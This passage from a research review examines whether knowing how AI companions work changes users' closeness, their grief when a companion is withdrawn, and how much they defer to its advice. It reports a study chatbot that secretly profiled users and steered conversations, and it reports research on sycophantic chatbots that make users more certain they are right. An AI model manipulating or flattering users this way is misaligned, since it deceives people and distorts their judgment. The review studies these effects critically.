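In some studies, how close people feel to a partner does depend on whether they believe it is an AI. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) found in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* that people whose partner was labelled as an AI grew closer to it, but ended up less close than people who thought their partner was human.

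Individual users also differ in how they react to a chatbot they know isn't human. In *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, one man who had turned to ChatGPT for emotional support said, "It felt good, even though I wasn't talking to a human." In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, a study of a chatbot for coping with stress, one participant found "the whole mimicking empathy" annoying. Another could tell it was a bot, but said "it still felt like it was trying to be understanding".

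If closeness comes from the quality of the replies, knowing how they are produced should make little difference as long as the replies stay the same. But this knowledge may weaken some of the three parts of perceived responsiveness more than others. A reply that identifies exactly what upset someone about a meeting can make her feel understood even if she knows that a program generated it. Feeling cared for depends more on the motive she sees behind the reply, so learning that a company had tuned its warmth to keep subscribers might damage that feeling but leave her sense of being understood intact. This is a conjecture, and testing it would require measuring the three parts separately before and after such a disclosure.

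The experimental evidence that perceived responsiveness causes closeness to chatbots is stronger than that for the other processes. But Telari and colleagues measured closeness after a single conversation, and attentive replies might matter less, or much more, after a year of conversations.

### Users who saw a chatbot's plans for them

Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, showed people the hidden workings of a chatbot they had been talking to for weeks. The 22 adults chatted with Day, a companion the researchers had built, over an average of about 26 days. They knew Day was an AI made to mimic a person, but they did not know that before each session another language model read their entire chat history, wrote a psychological profile of them and set goals for the next conversation. The researchers also switched Day's instructions on fixed dates, telling it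 either to pursue each topic in depth or to act bored and change the subject.

In a final interview, the researchers showed all the participants their profiles, stored memories and goals. One woman, who drank coffee every day although she disliked it, learned that one of Day's goals was to explore what this ritual meant to her. The interview mainly gave participants product knowledge, because they learned what the makers had set the chatbot up to do.

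The disclosure changed how all 22 participants saw their conversations. One concluded that Day had been "the mastermind of our conversation". Eleven looked back more critically at moments when Day had seemed to learn from them. One, for example, had thought Day noticed a reluctance to go deeper, but its instructions at the time were to keep changing topics with everyone.

Yet participants said that Day "wanted depth" or "decided to move on", and 16 of the 22 continued to credit it with adapting to them. One dismissed the disclosure, saying that nobody needs to know how a vacuum cleaner works to vacuum. Yun and colleagues call this attitude pragmatic anthropomorphism, which means treating a system as a social partner while knowing that it is artificial.

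Some of this may just be a convenient way of talking, but that is a weaker explanation for the feelings people reported from the month of chatting. One man stopped telling Day absurd stories, such as that he liked eating pencils, because "it felt like I was being mean to someone". He knew throughout that Day was an AI, much as Weizenbaum's secretary knew she was typing to a machine.

A companion may be able to drop some of its false claims without losing what users like about it. Five participants objected when Day claimed to have done physical things, such as making coffee. One of them said this pretence made her less immersed, and wished Day had simply admitted that it couldn't eat lunch.

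Yun and colleagues studied who seemed to control the conversation and did not measure attachment. They paid their participants, who were mostly young and well educated, and told them to chat as if strangers in a coffee shop might overhear. The researchers disclosed Day's goals at the end, so the study shows how people talked about Day once they knew them, but not how they would have talked to it.

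### Blake Lemoine

Day's users often reacted to it in ways that did not match their stated beliefs. Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who said that LaMDA was sentient, acted consistently with his. He published transcripts of his conversations and sought legal representation for the model, and Google dismissed him. Shevlin considers this a fairly clear case of unironic belief, because few people would take such risks for make-believe.

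Lemoine also argued for his belief, telling the *Washington Post* in 2022 that he decided whether something was a person by talking to it, and that it did not matter whether it had a brain or a billion lines of code. Someone who holds this view can accept every fact about how LaMDA produced its sentences and consider those facts irrelevant to whether it was a person.

Few if any experts agreed with him about LaMDA. Knowledge could protect most engineers and still have failed to protect this one.

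### Knowing a fact and having it in mind

Those who think that knowledge protects people can reasonably reply to much of this evidence that a person can know a fact without thinking of it when it matters. Someone who could explain next-word prediction in an exam may not think of it while telling a companion about her father's illness. The theory by Epley and colleagues gives a reason to expect this, because it holds that knowledge about humans comes to mind more easily than knowledge about machines. If so, studies in which people learn something and then talk to a chatbot much later may underestimate the effect that the right knowledge could have if it came to mind during the conversation.

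One of Day's users had studied molecular biology and economics, and he noticed during the chats when Day was drawing on something he had said earlier. He said that, because of what he knew, he never felt that he wasn't in control. But he would rather not have known about Day's strategies, because he would have been "constantly thinking about it" and looking for hooks. He evidently expected such knowledge to change the experience if it stayed in his mind, though others might get used to it within a week.

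The first experiment with Nao is evidence against the reply, because the children heard the facts while they were with the robot and still felt about as close to it. However, those facts concerned the robot's mental capacities, and the experiment did not test whether adults would feel differently about a companion if they learned about its aims during a conversation.

A stronger test would tell two groups of companion users the same fact, one group a week in advance and the other at the moment it applied. For the second group, a note beside "I missed you" might explain that a timer had triggered the message. If timing matters, the second group should be less attached several months later. Researchers would also have to check whether people had stopped reading the notes by then.

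Yun and colleagues recommend a gentler approach they call translucent design, which lets users look up a chatbot's current strategy and memories whenever they want. This would suit people who find constant explanations tiresome, and 12 of the 22 participants wanted some control of this kind, such as telling Day to "stop digging so deep on days I'm tired". But users have to remember to look, and someone absorbed in a conversation may be the least likely to.

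## Whether understanding softens grief when a companion is changed or withdrawn

The second hypothesis holds that people who know less about a companion grieve more when it is discontinued. A user who never looked up how her companion worked may start reading about it once it starts to sound like someone else.

Someone who doesn't understand how a companion works might grieve more because they had become more attached to it, or because they believe a conscious being has died. Someone who doesn't know the company's plans might just be unprepared. Researchers have collected a lot of evidence that users grieve, but much less on whether either kind of ignorance makes the grief worse.

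### The Replika and GPT-5 updates

In February 2023, Replika's developer abruptly removed the app's erotic role-play. Italy's data protection authority had raised concerns about risks to minors, but adult subscribers in other countries lost the feature too, and some took the loss as a romantic rejection. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o from most ChatGPT users, many of whom found the new model colder.

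De Freitas and colleagues treated both updates as natural experiments, meaning changes that researchers study but did not arrange. In a 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, which Boles (2026) describes in *Chatbot attachment issues*, they analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums devoted to Replika and ChatGPT, comparing the 30 days before each update with the 30 days after. They classified posts as positive, neutral or negative, identified the main emotion, and recorded any mention of loss or mental health.

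| | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about losing an attachment that also mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

Sadness and anger about loss also became more common, and users of both products wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". The mental-health figures apply only to posts that expressed this kind of loss. They are counts of terms such as "depressed", "suicide" and "can't cope", which are signs of distress but not diagnoses.

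De Freitas cautions that people who post on Reddit are self-selected and probably use chatbots more than most. An update can also change who posts. Suppose a forum had 100 posts in the month before an update, 13 of them negative. If the regulars' moods and posts stayed the same the next month while newcomers added 40 complaints, the negative share would rise to 38%. The newcomers' grief could still be real, but the percentages do not show how many users felt it.

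Negative posts rose by 25 percentage points on the Replika forum and by 13 on the ChatGPT forum. The larger rise on the Replika forum fits Replika's focus on intimate relationships. It could also reflect a difference in what the two groups of users knew about AI, or the fact that Replika's update came without warning while OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance. The updates differed in too many ways to tell which explanation is right by comparing them.

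### What users wrote after losing GPT-4o

Users protested on X under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers coded all of them. About 27% of the posts expressed a bond with the model as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. Only 381 accounts wrote these posts, an average of nearly four each, so a fairly small group of committed protesters may have strongly influenced the results. People may also exaggerate their grief or anger in such posts because they are writing for an audience.

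Grief and protest in the posts seem to have had partly different causes. Among the 31 posts that described the change with words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% made claims about users' rights, compared with about 15% of the others. Words of friendship, grief or betrayal were about equally common in both groups, at 13% and 14%. Losing the choice of model therefore seems to explain the demand for rights better than the mourning, although 31 posts are too few to be sure. If so, explaining the reasons for a change might make users less angry with the company without making them miss the companion any less.

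Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, compared 74 Japanese posts with 76 English ones from the first 48 hours. Attachment appeared in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. The English posts contained more jokes, insults and criticism of the company. Naito's explanation is that Japanese culture encourages people to see themselves in terms of their relationships, whereas Western cultures emphasize independence more.

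Part of the gap may come from the method. Naito was the only human coder, with an AI model as the second, and the two disagreed on 27 of the 150 posts. Naito's rule was to put posts with an unclear emotional tone in the more emotional category. Such posts were more common in Japanese, so the rule would tend to raise the Japanese figure.

The study did not measure what either group knew about AI, but it shows why it is hard to use posts to study how knowledge affects grief. Groups may differ in how openly they write about loss, and so may experts and other users. A heartbroken programmer might write only that the new model is worse at following instructions, and a researcher would count her post as a technical complaint.

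### People who grieved although they knew

The companion app Soulmate closed in 2023. In the days before and after the shutdown, Banks asked 58 users about the loss (*Deletion, departure, death*, 2024). Most experienced it as a literal or metaphorical death. Users often worked through the coming loss with the companion itself, and most coped by saving its persona to recreate on another platform. A few were merely disappointed while others were deeply distraught, according to Syracuse iSchool, where Banks works.

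One user, Mike, said that losing his companion Anne felt like losing the love of his life. Yet Banks said the people she talked to knew the chatbot was not a real person, according to *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*, a Scientific American article reprinted from *Nature*. She summarised their attitude as "even if it's not real, my feelings about the connection are".

People can therefore grieve deeply without mistaking a chatbot for a human being. Banks's study doesn't show whether knowledge reduces grief, because all the users apparently knew that their chatbot wasn't human, and there was no less informed group to compare them with. That knowledge is also very basic. Someone can know that Anne is not a person without knowing how the app stored her memories or what produced her replies. The users were volunteers from an online forum, so those who felt the loss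 most may have been the most likely to take part.

*Abrupt Termination*, by inbetweenminds, briefly mentions that owners of Sony's robot dog Aibo held funerals for their dogs after the company stopped repairing them in 2014. These owners almost certainly knew that Aibo was a machine, since the end of repairs threatened it. If anything, an owner who understood how much Aibo depended on spare parts had more reason to think that a breakdown would be permanent. But a funeral is also a public ritual, and holding one does not show how strongly a person grieves.

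*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026), a study of posts on five Reddit forums about the end of chatbot relationships, quotes a married man who had role-played as a prince with a female knight as his protector. He uninstalled the app because he decided it was taking up too much of his life. "I know she was just lines of code," he wrote, but he felt empty and broken. He knew roughly what she was and had chosen the day himself, so neither a mistake about her nature nor a lack of warning can explain his grief. In general, though, Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who ended the relationship themselves were more likely to move on.

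### What a model change takes away

Whether explaining an update could comfort users depends partly on what they think they have lost. An explanation could correct the mistake if they are mourning something the update left intact, but it would only confirm the loss if the update did take it away. The table shows how this distinction applies when a company replaces the model but keeps the service running.

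| What the user may miss | What happens to it when the company replaces the model |
|---|---|
| The model | The user loses access, but the company can bring it back if it has kept a copy |
| The persona | The instructions may stay the same, but the new model carries them out in its own manner |
| The stored memories | The software can supply the same notes to the new model |
| The shared history | The conversations still took place, but with a different model |

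A complete shutdown can take the memories as well, unless users have saved them.

Users may disagree about what makes a companion the same individual. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (Ru, 2026) proposes that people consider how the companion looks and sounds, how it usually behaves, and what it has been to them, and that they weigh these differently. Ru developed the theory for robots that live with people for years and offers no new data, but it may explain why one update can affect two users so differently. A man who loved his companion's dry humour may feel that it has gone even though every stored note is intact. A woman who cares more about their shared past may accept the new version once it mentions the holiday they planned together.

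One #Keep4o user wrote of Rui, their companion on ChatGPT, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." This is fairly accurate about what a model change does, though it can look as if the user had mistaken a version of a product for a person. Rui's manner depended on the model as well as on his instructions and memories, so replacing GPT-4o could change it.

Another user, quoted by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, explained this reasoning. The user had an "AI family" in GPT-4o and realised that its GPT-5 successors would have the same memories but would not be the same beings, because each numbered model is "literally a different neural network". Moving a companion elsewhere can cause the same problem. A man interviewed for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) tried to transfer his romantic companion from ChatGPT to another platform and recovered only "a xerox of a Xerox".

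Still, the technical facts do not settle whether the new version is Rui. Someone who thinks of Rui as a character could say that different models can play him, as different actors play Hamlet. The Soulmate users who recreated their companions on other platforms may have thought of them this way. They may have understood the technology just as well as Rui's user did, because both views are compatible with the same account of how a companion works.

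### Whether the newer models were less empathetic

Many users also said that the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. That claim is easier to test than whether Rui survived. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) ran GPT-4o and two later models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, through the same 14 scripted conversations five times each. In one, the user was a lonely retiree who was becoming dependent on the AI, and in another, a 17-year-old who had self-harmed. A language model then scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

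| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were not statistically significant, but those in the other two measures were. Early in the conversation about self-harm, GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6, while GPT-5-mini's never dropped below 7.8. Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in safety behaviour for a loss of empathy. They suggest that GPT-4o's less consistent replies included some unusually moving ones, which users remembered. They did not test this explanation, and o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more than GPT-4o's.

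The results are weaker evidence against the users than the paper's title implies. Keeman and Keeman tested GPT-5-mini, not the full GPT-5. No human rated the replies, and the scoring tool belongs to the first author's company. Average empathy scores were almost 9 out of 10, which left little room for one model to score higher than another. A reader might notice differences in rhythm or humour that an empathy score does not measure.

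Even a perfect test of empathy would address only part of the users' complaint. A widow does not get her husband back by meeting an equally kind man. If GPT-5 were exactly as empathetic as GPT-4o, users who called GPT-5 cold would be wrong, but Rui's user could still be right that Rui was gone.

### How knowledge could ease grief or sharpen it

Some beliefs about a discontinuation add to the pain of missing a companion. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found users who thought their companion was still intact but the company was holding it captive. One wrote that an upgrade had possessed their "soulmate", and others described companions trapped behind a safety layer. These users often kept looking for ways to free the companion. Learning that no hidden copy is running behind the new replies could ease their worry about the companion, and perhaps their guilt about giving up.

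Knowledge did not end this search for everyone. One user kept loading old conversations and letters into new chats while expecting the companion to "glitch, and die again". The user called this an addiction and could not stop. The philosopher Tamar Gendler's distinction between belief and alief fits this case, since the user believed the attempts were futile but still felt the urge to make them.

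Some of the talk about captivity is also more accurate than it sounds. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) notes that ChatGPT began to redirect some sensitive conversations to other models automatically. A user who complains that something else took over when she mentioned her feelings may be describing what happened, in which case understanding the mechanism would confirm her complaint.

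Knowing how a companion AI works can intensify grief by removing a comforting belief. Someone who thinks of ChatGPT as one continuous being may regard GPT-5 as the same friend in an odd mood, and get used to it. Someone who knows that the company has switched to a different model may conclude that her friend ceased to exist at the launch. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that the small minority who identified their companion with the model tended to accept that it had changed instead of trying to repair it. The same knowledge might therefore make the first days harder but the following months easier. However, the researchers studied separate posts and did not follow the same people over time.

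Users who know how models work also have a reason for hope that people mourning a human don't have. A model is a stored set of numbers, so a company that has kept them can run it again. Users who refused to accept the loss of GPT-4o in August 2025 were right, because OpenAI restored it. The company withdrew it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, an event covered in Wu's (2026) study of 61,846 posts, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. A user who knows that the company could bring her companion back may find it hard to stop waiting. Psychologists call a loss that a person can neither confirm nor rule out an ambiguous loss, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues argue that this ambiguity makes grief harder to resolve.

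They also found that users who strongly anthropomorphised their companions expressed more intense grief. This is weak evidence that ignorance makes grief worse, because they judged both anthropomorphism and grief from the same posts. They took a personal name, "he" or "she", and words such as "soulmate" as signs of strong anthropomorphism, and words such as "heartbroken" as signs of intense grief, but someone in distress may use more of both. Anthropomorphic language is also a poor measure of ignorance, since the user who pointed out that each model is a different neural network also called the models a family.

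### Knowing that the change is coming

A user can know when a companion will be withdrawn without knowing anything about how language models work, and even an engineer who understands them thoroughly can be surprised to find her companion gone.

Soulmate's users had about a week's notice, according to Do and colleagues, while Replika's users had none before the change of February 2023. The GPT-5 case falls in between. OpenAI advertised the new model, but users could know it was coming without knowing they would lose the old one. One user who had relied on GPT-4o for creative work complained of losing it without prior notice.

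The clearest evidence that advance warning helps comes from an experiment. In *No Time to Say Goodbye*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) ended people's immersive interaction with an AI either suddenly or after a warning. The warning reduced feelings of loss by about 1.55 standard deviations among people who had felt a strong one-sided bond with the AI, and by 0.81 among the others. Both effects are large, but an interaction set up for an experiment may be much easier to part with than a companion of several years.

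Results from real discontinuations are less encouraging. Do and colleagues compiled 30 cases in which a company changed or ended a companion, and analysed 19 of them using about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments. They compared the two weeks after each change with the 90 days before it, and used three unrelated forums as a comparison to account for wider trends. On average across the cases, the odds that a post contained language typical of anxiety rose immediately by about 10%.

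The size of the immediate reaction depended most consistently on whether the change removed something users relied on to keep the relationship going. When it did, the jump in the odds of lonely language was about 35% larger. Lack of adequate notice made no detectable difference to the immediate reaction, but it was associated with a gradual rise afterwards in the odds of depressive language, of about 1.4% a day relative to cases with notice. Over two weeks, that rate would leave the odds about 21% higher, but the estimate is uncertain enough to be compatible with no effect.

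This does not refute the experiment by Kim and colleagues. With only nineteen cases, it is hard to separate the effect of notice from everything else that differed between them. Do and colleagues also recorded only whether the notice was adequate, so a week's notice and several months' notice could be classed the same. Users who were warned may have started grieving on the day of the announcement, which would make their reaction to the change itself harder to detect.

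Advance notice may help because it gives people something to do. Soulmate's users had time to say goodbye and save their companions' personas, whereas one #Keep4o user regretted never getting to say goodbye to a companion called Hugh. Many Soulmate users still grieved deeply despite a week's warning. People who know the date may also spend the remaining time dreading it.

### The data that would test the hypothesis

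None of these studies measured what users knew about how their companions worked, and no published study of discontinuation seems to have done so. The quotations from users show that well-informed people can grieve, but researchers select quotations because they are interesting, and a few of them cannot show whether well-informed people grieve more or less than others.

Surveying users after a shutdown would not be enough to show whether understanding softens grief. People who have lost a companion have a strong reason to find out what happened, so grief can lead to knowledge. The user with the AI family wrote of having "finally understood" what would happen if the model went away. If many bereaved users learn this way, a survey could find that the best-informed people grieve most, even if their knowledge did not contribute to their grief.

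To find out whether understanding softens grief, researchers would need to test what users understand before a companion is discontinued, preferably before the company announces it. They could ask separately about the mechanism, such as whether a new model keeps the old one's manner, and about the product, such as whether the company has promised to keep the current version. They would also need to measure attachment beforehand, and then grief after a week, a month and half a year, using a questionnaire instead of counting sad words in posts. Keeping in touch with people who left the service would be important, because they may have grieved much less or much more than those who stayed.

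Measuring attachment first matters because knowledge could affect grief in opposite directions at once. Suppose, as an invented example, that these two equations hold:

attachment = 5 − 0.4 × knowledge

grief = 1 + 0.6 × attachment + 0.2 × knowledge

Here, people who know more are less attached, but at the same level of attachment they grieve more, perhaps because they understand that the loss is final. A user with a knowledge score of 2 has an attachment of 4.2 and a grief score of 3.92, while a user with a knowledge score of 7 has an attachment of only 2.2 but a grief score of 3.72. If both had an attachment of 4, the better-informed user would score a full point higher on grief. A researcher who compared only knowledge and grief would find almost no relationship, because knowledge has two substantial effects that nearly cancel out.

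An experiment would be more convincing. When a company retires a companion, it could give every user the same notice and offer half of them, chosen at random, an explanation of what the new model will and will not keep. An 80% chance of detecting a difference in grief of 0.3 standard deviations would require about 175 people in each group, far more than the 58 in Banks's study. With a still larger sample, researchers could check whether the explanation affected people who identified their companion with the model differently from people who thought of it as a character that another model could play.

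Randomly withholding notice would be harder to justify, since the experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that a warning helps. But companies already differ in how much notice they give. Sixth Tone reports that when new Chinese rules took effect in July 2026, Alibaba's Qwen closed its companion features at once, while ByteDance's Doubao gave users three months to move their characters elsewhere. Researchers who had already measured users' knowledge and attachment on both services could have compared how the two groups coped.

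## Whether people who know less defer more

The third hypothesis holds that people who know less about a companion defer to it more. Researchers can test this much faster than they can study grief, because a person can accept or reject advice within a minute. Most experiments have used factual questions and general-purpose chatbots, so the results apply to companions only indirectly.

### Measuring deference

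Psychologists who study advice often ask a person for an estimate, show him someone else's, and let him revise his own. They then calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose a man guesses that a jar holds 40 sweets, a chatbot suggests 60, and he settles on 55. He raised his guess by 15 when the advice was 20 higher, so the weight he gave the advice is 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75. The weight would be 0 if he had ignored the advice and 1 if he had adopted it completely. According to *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), people usually discount advice and stay too close to their own first estimate.

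The weight does not measure whether he was right to listen. It is 0.75 whether the jar holds 58 sweets, in which case his error fell from 18 to 3, or 42, in which case his error rose from 2 to 13. People who know less might follow all advice more readily, or they might be worse at telling good advice from bad. The first does them no harm if the advice is good, but the second will eventually harm them.

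Ignoring correct AI advice and following incorrect advice are both common mistakes. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students who solved quiz problems with ChatGPT, found that students ignored a correct suggestion and then answered wrongly in 14.6% of cases, and followed an incorrect one in only about 4%. Following incorrect advice can be a much bigger problem when the chatbot is usually wrong. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports an experiment in which researchers deliberately chose a model that was usually wrong. Accuracy was 27% among people without AI and 9% among people with it. Offering money for good answers raised accuracy among people with AI to only 16%.

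### Believing that the adviser is intelligent

People who know less about chatbots may defer to them more because they see too much of a mind in them and so trust their advice. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, examined the link between seeing a mind and taking advice. They asked 410 US adults 40 questions about which of two countries, such as Colombia and Germany, had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The choices came from people who had done the task earlier, which let the researchers control the advice. It was right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants were.

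Weight of advice measures how far people move an estimate toward the advice, so the researchers could not calculate it for a choice between two countries. Instead, they counted how often participants switched answers when the advice contradicted them, which was 58% of the time. Accuracy stayed at 63% because the advice was no better than the participants' own judgment.

Participants also rated, from 1 to 100, how capable ChatGPT was of ten mental states related to intelligence, such as reasoning and memory, and ten related to feeling, such as happiness and fear. On average, they gave it 59 for intelligence and 12 for feeling. People who rated its intelligence 25 points higher switched more often, by roughly ten percentage points, as calculated from the published model. People who rated it higher on feeling switched slightly less often.

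On this evidence, convincing people that a chatbot has no feelings would not make them follow its factual advice less, and might make them follow it slightly more. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may see an emotional AI as volatile or biased. Knowledge that lowered people's opinion of a chatbot's intelligence would be more likely to reduce deference, but a high opinion isn't mistaken if the chatbot does know more geography than its user.

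The study also found that people who thought ChatGPT more likely to be conscious reported more trust in its advice in general but did not take more of it. Van Straten and colleagues found that children trusted a robot less after hearing what it lacked, but given this gap between reported trust and behavior, that is weak evidence that the children would have followed less of its advice.

Colombatto and colleagues measured beliefs without changing them, so people who readily take advice may think well of any adviser. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, varied the chatbot itself, instructing it to be more or less competent and more or less warm with 58 participants. Trust was 2.3 points higher on a seven-point scale for the most competent version than for the least, but only 0.6 points higher for the warmest than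 for the coldest. With another 57 people, they varied how much the chatbot seemed to share the user's feelings. People found it more human when it seemed to share their feelings more, but they did not trust it more.

### What lessons about AI change

Chen and colleagues' video on how language models generate text did not lower mind attribution, but it had a narrow effect on behavior in their second experiment. In that experiment, 604 US adults who used language models at most twice a week watched the machine, tool or companion video, or no video, and answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. In one answer, for example, Theta stated that Jamaica had completely banned diving at the sunken city of Port Royal, and then that licensed companies offered dives there.

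| Share of participants' answers that matched Theta's | Machine video | All participants |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 75% | 75% |
| Theta's answer was consistent | 87% | 85% |
| Theta's answer contradicted itself | 57% | 62% |

The machine video did not change overall reliance, but it made people warier of answers that contradicted themselves, perhaps by giving them a reason to take a visible fault seriously. Wrong answers without a contradiction had no such visible fault. Across all four groups, people agreed with Theta's wrong answers 80% of the time and its right ones 71%, though the difference was not statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may already have held the same wrong beliefs. The study did not ask people for their own answers first, so its measure of reliance also counts those who would have given Theta's answer without seeing it.

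Being warier of contradictions would not necessarily have made participants more accurate, since half of the contradictory answers were right. Overall, participants answered 45% of questions correctly whether or not Theta contradicted itself.

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with high school seniors. Some students read a text about how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it properly. All the students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. They adopted the wrong recommendations 52.1% of the time. Reading the text did not reduce this, but students who had read it ignored correct recommendations more often.

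A simple calculation shows how general scepticism can backfire. Suppose, as an invented example, that a chatbot answers questions with two options and is right 80% of the time:

- A user who always follows it gets 80% right.
- A user who has learned that it errs a fifth of the time, and rejects a random fifth of its answers, gets 68% right. She keeps four fifths of the good answers (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) and rejects one fifth of the bad ones (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04).
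- A user who can recognise half of its errors and accepts everything else gets 90% right.

The sceptical user knows more about the chatbot than the trusting user, yet does worse, because she knows how often it is wrong but can't tell which of its answers are wrong.

Longer teaching may help people judge particular answers. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a two-hour workshop improved how well pupils in grades 8 and 9 judged whether a chatbot's answers were correct. The researchers did not assign the 116 participants individually at random, so differences between classes could explain some of the improvement. Pupils' ratings of their own AI knowledge did not predict their performance.

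### Knowing the subject

Recognising an error usually takes knowledge of the subject. Someone who knows the populations of Colombia and Germany can reject a wrong answer about them and accept a right one, even if she knows nothing about language models.

Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, studied subject knowledge in an experiment where 1,256 people, mostly in the US, asked an AI adviser how to invest their savings. The adviser came in eight versions, which varied its image (a photo of a person or a picture of a computer), its name ("David" or a code such as "bot#156") and its style (friendly or machine-like). Afterwards, participants rated how human the adviser seemed, how much they trusted it and how risky it would be to follow its recommendation.

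The adviser's design did not directly change trust. This is not very surprising, because the eight versions accounted for less than 2% of the variation in how humanlike people found it. In a larger experiment in six countries, *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) had more success in making a chatbot seem human but still found no general rise in trust. For example, some design choices raised reported trust in Brazil but lowered it in Japan.

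In Reani and colleagues' study, participants who found the financial adviser more human trusted it more, but this link was weaker among those who rated their financial knowledge highly. Each extra point of perceived human-likeness went with about 0.25 points more trust in the adviser's competence among people who rated their knowledge low and 0.17 points more among those who rated it high, as calculated from the published model. People who trusted its competence more also saw less risk in its recommendation.

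This is some evidence that knowing a subject makes people less susceptible to an adviser's humanlike manner, but not that knowledgeable people defer less. Participants who rated their financial knowledge higher trusted the adviser slightly more overall, and nobody had to invest any money. Their ratings may also reflect confidence rather than knowledge of finance.

Researchers do not seem to have directly compared knowledge of the subject with knowledge of AI. For factual advice, subject knowledge probably protects people more, because it helps them reject bad answers without also rejecting good ones. But people mostly ask for advice on things they do not know well. Knowledge of AI can then help if it includes which questions a chatbot tends to get wrong and how to check the answers.

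Advice from a companion is different because the subject is often the user's own life. A user who has quarrelled with her sister knows far more about the quarrel than the companion does, but she may still be a poor judge of who was unfair. If the companion agrees with her, she cannot tell from her knowledge of the quarrel how much weight to give its opinion. She could judge this better if she knew that the model had only her account to go on, and that its training may have favoured replies that users like. The second fact is product knowledge, which neither Chen and colleagues' video nor Puppart and Aru's text focused on.

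### AI literacy and overconfidence

Knowing about AI could also make people too sure of the results they get with it. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes two studies in which 246 and 452 people solved logic problems like those in the US law school admission test. In the smaller study, people who used a language model scored about three points above the usual level for the test but overestimated their scores by about four points. The Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the weakest performers typically overestimate themselves the most, became much weaker or disappeared when people used AI.

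Participants who were more AI-literate overestimated their performance more, according to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. This is evidence against the hypothesis that people who know less are the ones at risk. People who feel skilled with chatbots may take a fluent answer as a sign that they have used the tool well, and see no need to check it.

Overconfidence is not the same as deference, since a person can overrate answers she worked out alone. Self-ratings of AI literacy can also produce a link with overconfidence even if real knowledge has no effect, because someone who tends to overrate himself will give himself high marks for both reasoning and knowledge of AI. An objective test like the one Tully and colleagues developed would give a clearer answer. Overconfidence could be harder to notice in companion use than in a logic test, because users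 get no score for how they handle something like a divorce.

### Whether attachment raises deference

People who know less about AI might also defer to it more because they become more attached to it and attachment makes them more willing to follow its advice. Zhang and Sreepada found that people with a stronger emotional connection to AI trusted it more, but they did not test whether those people followed its advice.

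Colombatto and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. People who often used social AI such as Replika took less of ChatGPT's advice about populations than others did, even though they thought it more likely to be conscious. But this advice didn't come from their own companions, and they might still follow a companion's advice about a personal decision, such as whether to take a job.

Feeling understood seems to make people more inclined to ask an AI for advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,364 people spent three weeks either discussing personal topics with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI or using no AI. All groups were asked how inclined they were to seek advice from AI and from close friends and family.

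The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale in the flattering group than in the neutral one. In a mediation analysis, feeling understood by the AI accounted for 59% of this effect, while greater certainty did not explain it. *Tailored to you* (2026) similarly found that after a week of asking a chatbot for advice, people felt more comfortable asking it than asking friends or experts. Neither result shows that people followed the AI's suggestions.

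The weight of advice also misses some effects of flattery. If a user's first answer is 40 and the companion also says 40, the formula divides by zero and gives no result, but the user may become more certain and act on the answer. Stanford (2026) reports an effect of this kind in a summary of research published in *Science*. People who consulted agreeable chatbots about personal conflicts became more convinced that they were right and less empathetic, and they still preferred the agreeable chatbots. If someone then refuses to apologise, the chatbot has influenced her behaviour without changing her mind.

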